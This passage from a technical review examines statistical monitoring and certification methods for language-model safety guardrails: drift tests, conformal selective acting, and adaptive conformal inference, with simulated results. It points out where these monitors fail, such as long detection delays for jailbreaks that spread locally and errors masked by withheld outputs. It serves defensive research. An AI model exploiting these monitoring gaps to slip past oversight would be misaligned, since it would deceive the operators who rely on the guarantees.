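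Farran simulated 10,000 streams of numerical predictions, with a change after 2,500 observations. The test raised an alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region and spread. ADWIN, a common drift detector, had average delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations in the same settings and raised early alarms in 0.9% of streams. However, it has no bound on the probability of a false alarm over an unlimited stream. The long delay for local changes matters most for a guardrail, because a new jailbreak may at first affect only a small part of the traffic.

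After a long stable period, the test can miss a change altogether, because each new value joins the set that later values are compared with, so the difference fades. The test can also raise an alarm when calibration improves. The false alarm bound assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed until the drift begins, so an ordinary weekly cycle in topics could trigger an alarm. The test also needs an observed outcome for every prediction, which a halted response doesn't have unless the model finishes it.

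Xie notes that when a drift test raises an alarm, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and rebuild it under the new conditions. Until the new guarantee is ready, the operator can fall back on human review or switch off the affected feature. The old guarantee may have stopped holding hundreds of responses before the alarm.

### A certificate for one deployment

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) aims for a guarantee that holds at every point in one organisation's stream of traffic. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% errors among the answers its language model releases. The hospital keeps fine-tuning the model, so old calibration data may no longer apply.

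Their method tests 15 candidate thresholds at once. A verifier, such as a program that checks drug doses, labels every output. For each threshold that would have released the output, the method updates the evidence that this threshold meets the target $\alpha$:

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\big[1-\lambda_t\,(V_t-\alpha)\big],$$

where $V_t$ is 1 if the output fails the verifier's check and 0 if it passes, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake. The operator uses the most permissive threshold whose evidence has passed a fixed limit.

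With a 5% target and the largest stake the method allows, a pass multiplies the evidence by 1.026 and a failure halves it. If the operator tolerates a 5% failure probability, shared between the certificates and a safety margin for the thresholds, the evidence has to reach 600, which takes 247 passes in a row. Each failure adds about 27 more. With the method's more cautious default stake, it would take about 2,300 outputs even without errors. Khosravi and Huo reduce the number of live outputs needed by starting with evidence from labelled data collected before deployment.

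The guarantee assumes that a threshold that meets the target will keep meeting it. A new jailbreak could violate this assumption. The guarantee doesn't require exchangeable outputs. The main version of the method never withdraws a certificate. Another version erases all the evidence at scheduled times, and after each restart it needs roughly 100 to 400 outputs before it can certify a threshold again. Even when the assumption holds, the proven limit is the target plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more outputs.

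In 480 replayed streams, the error rate among released outputs never exceeded the target. It also stayed within the target in 100 streams built from five models that Khosravi and Huo fine-tuned while the models were running, and the method released more than half of the outputs. The targets in those five tests were high, between 15% and 40%. In 16 settings with deliberately unfavourable orderings, the error rate again never exceeded the target, but the method released nothing in nine of them, which contradicts Khosravi and Huo's claim that it keeps releasing outputs in every setting.

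For a guardrail, this certificate would limit the share of released responses that are unsafe, but not false alarms. If only one response in 1,000 is unsafe, releasing everything already meets a 5% target. A 0.05% target would be more useful, but certifying it with the same 15 thresholds and the largest stake takes about 26,000 labelled responses with no failures.

The verifier also has to label the outputs that the system withholds. If it labels only released outputs, the system gets no new evidence about more permissive thresholds and can't move to them. Khosravi and Huo state that labelling a random 10% of outputs preserves the guarantee but can make certification take up to ten times as long. With a streaming guardrail, the system would have to finish generating the halted responses in that sample before anyone could label them. The experiments used verifiers with fixed rules, whereas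 judging harmful text usually takes a person or another model, whose errors would affect the certificate.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after each output to keep the long-run average error near a target. It needs feedback only on released outputs and counts every withheld output as zero error. If a system withholds 75% of its outputs and 40% of the released ones are wrong, the average error is 10%, so the system appears to meet a 10% target. In Kotte's cross-dataset tests, this method missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers at every step size tried. Kotte attributes this to the missing feedback on withheld outputs. An anytime-valid monitor given every outcome certified none of the 16 transfers, but it released 65% to 97% of outputs on streams where the target was achievable.
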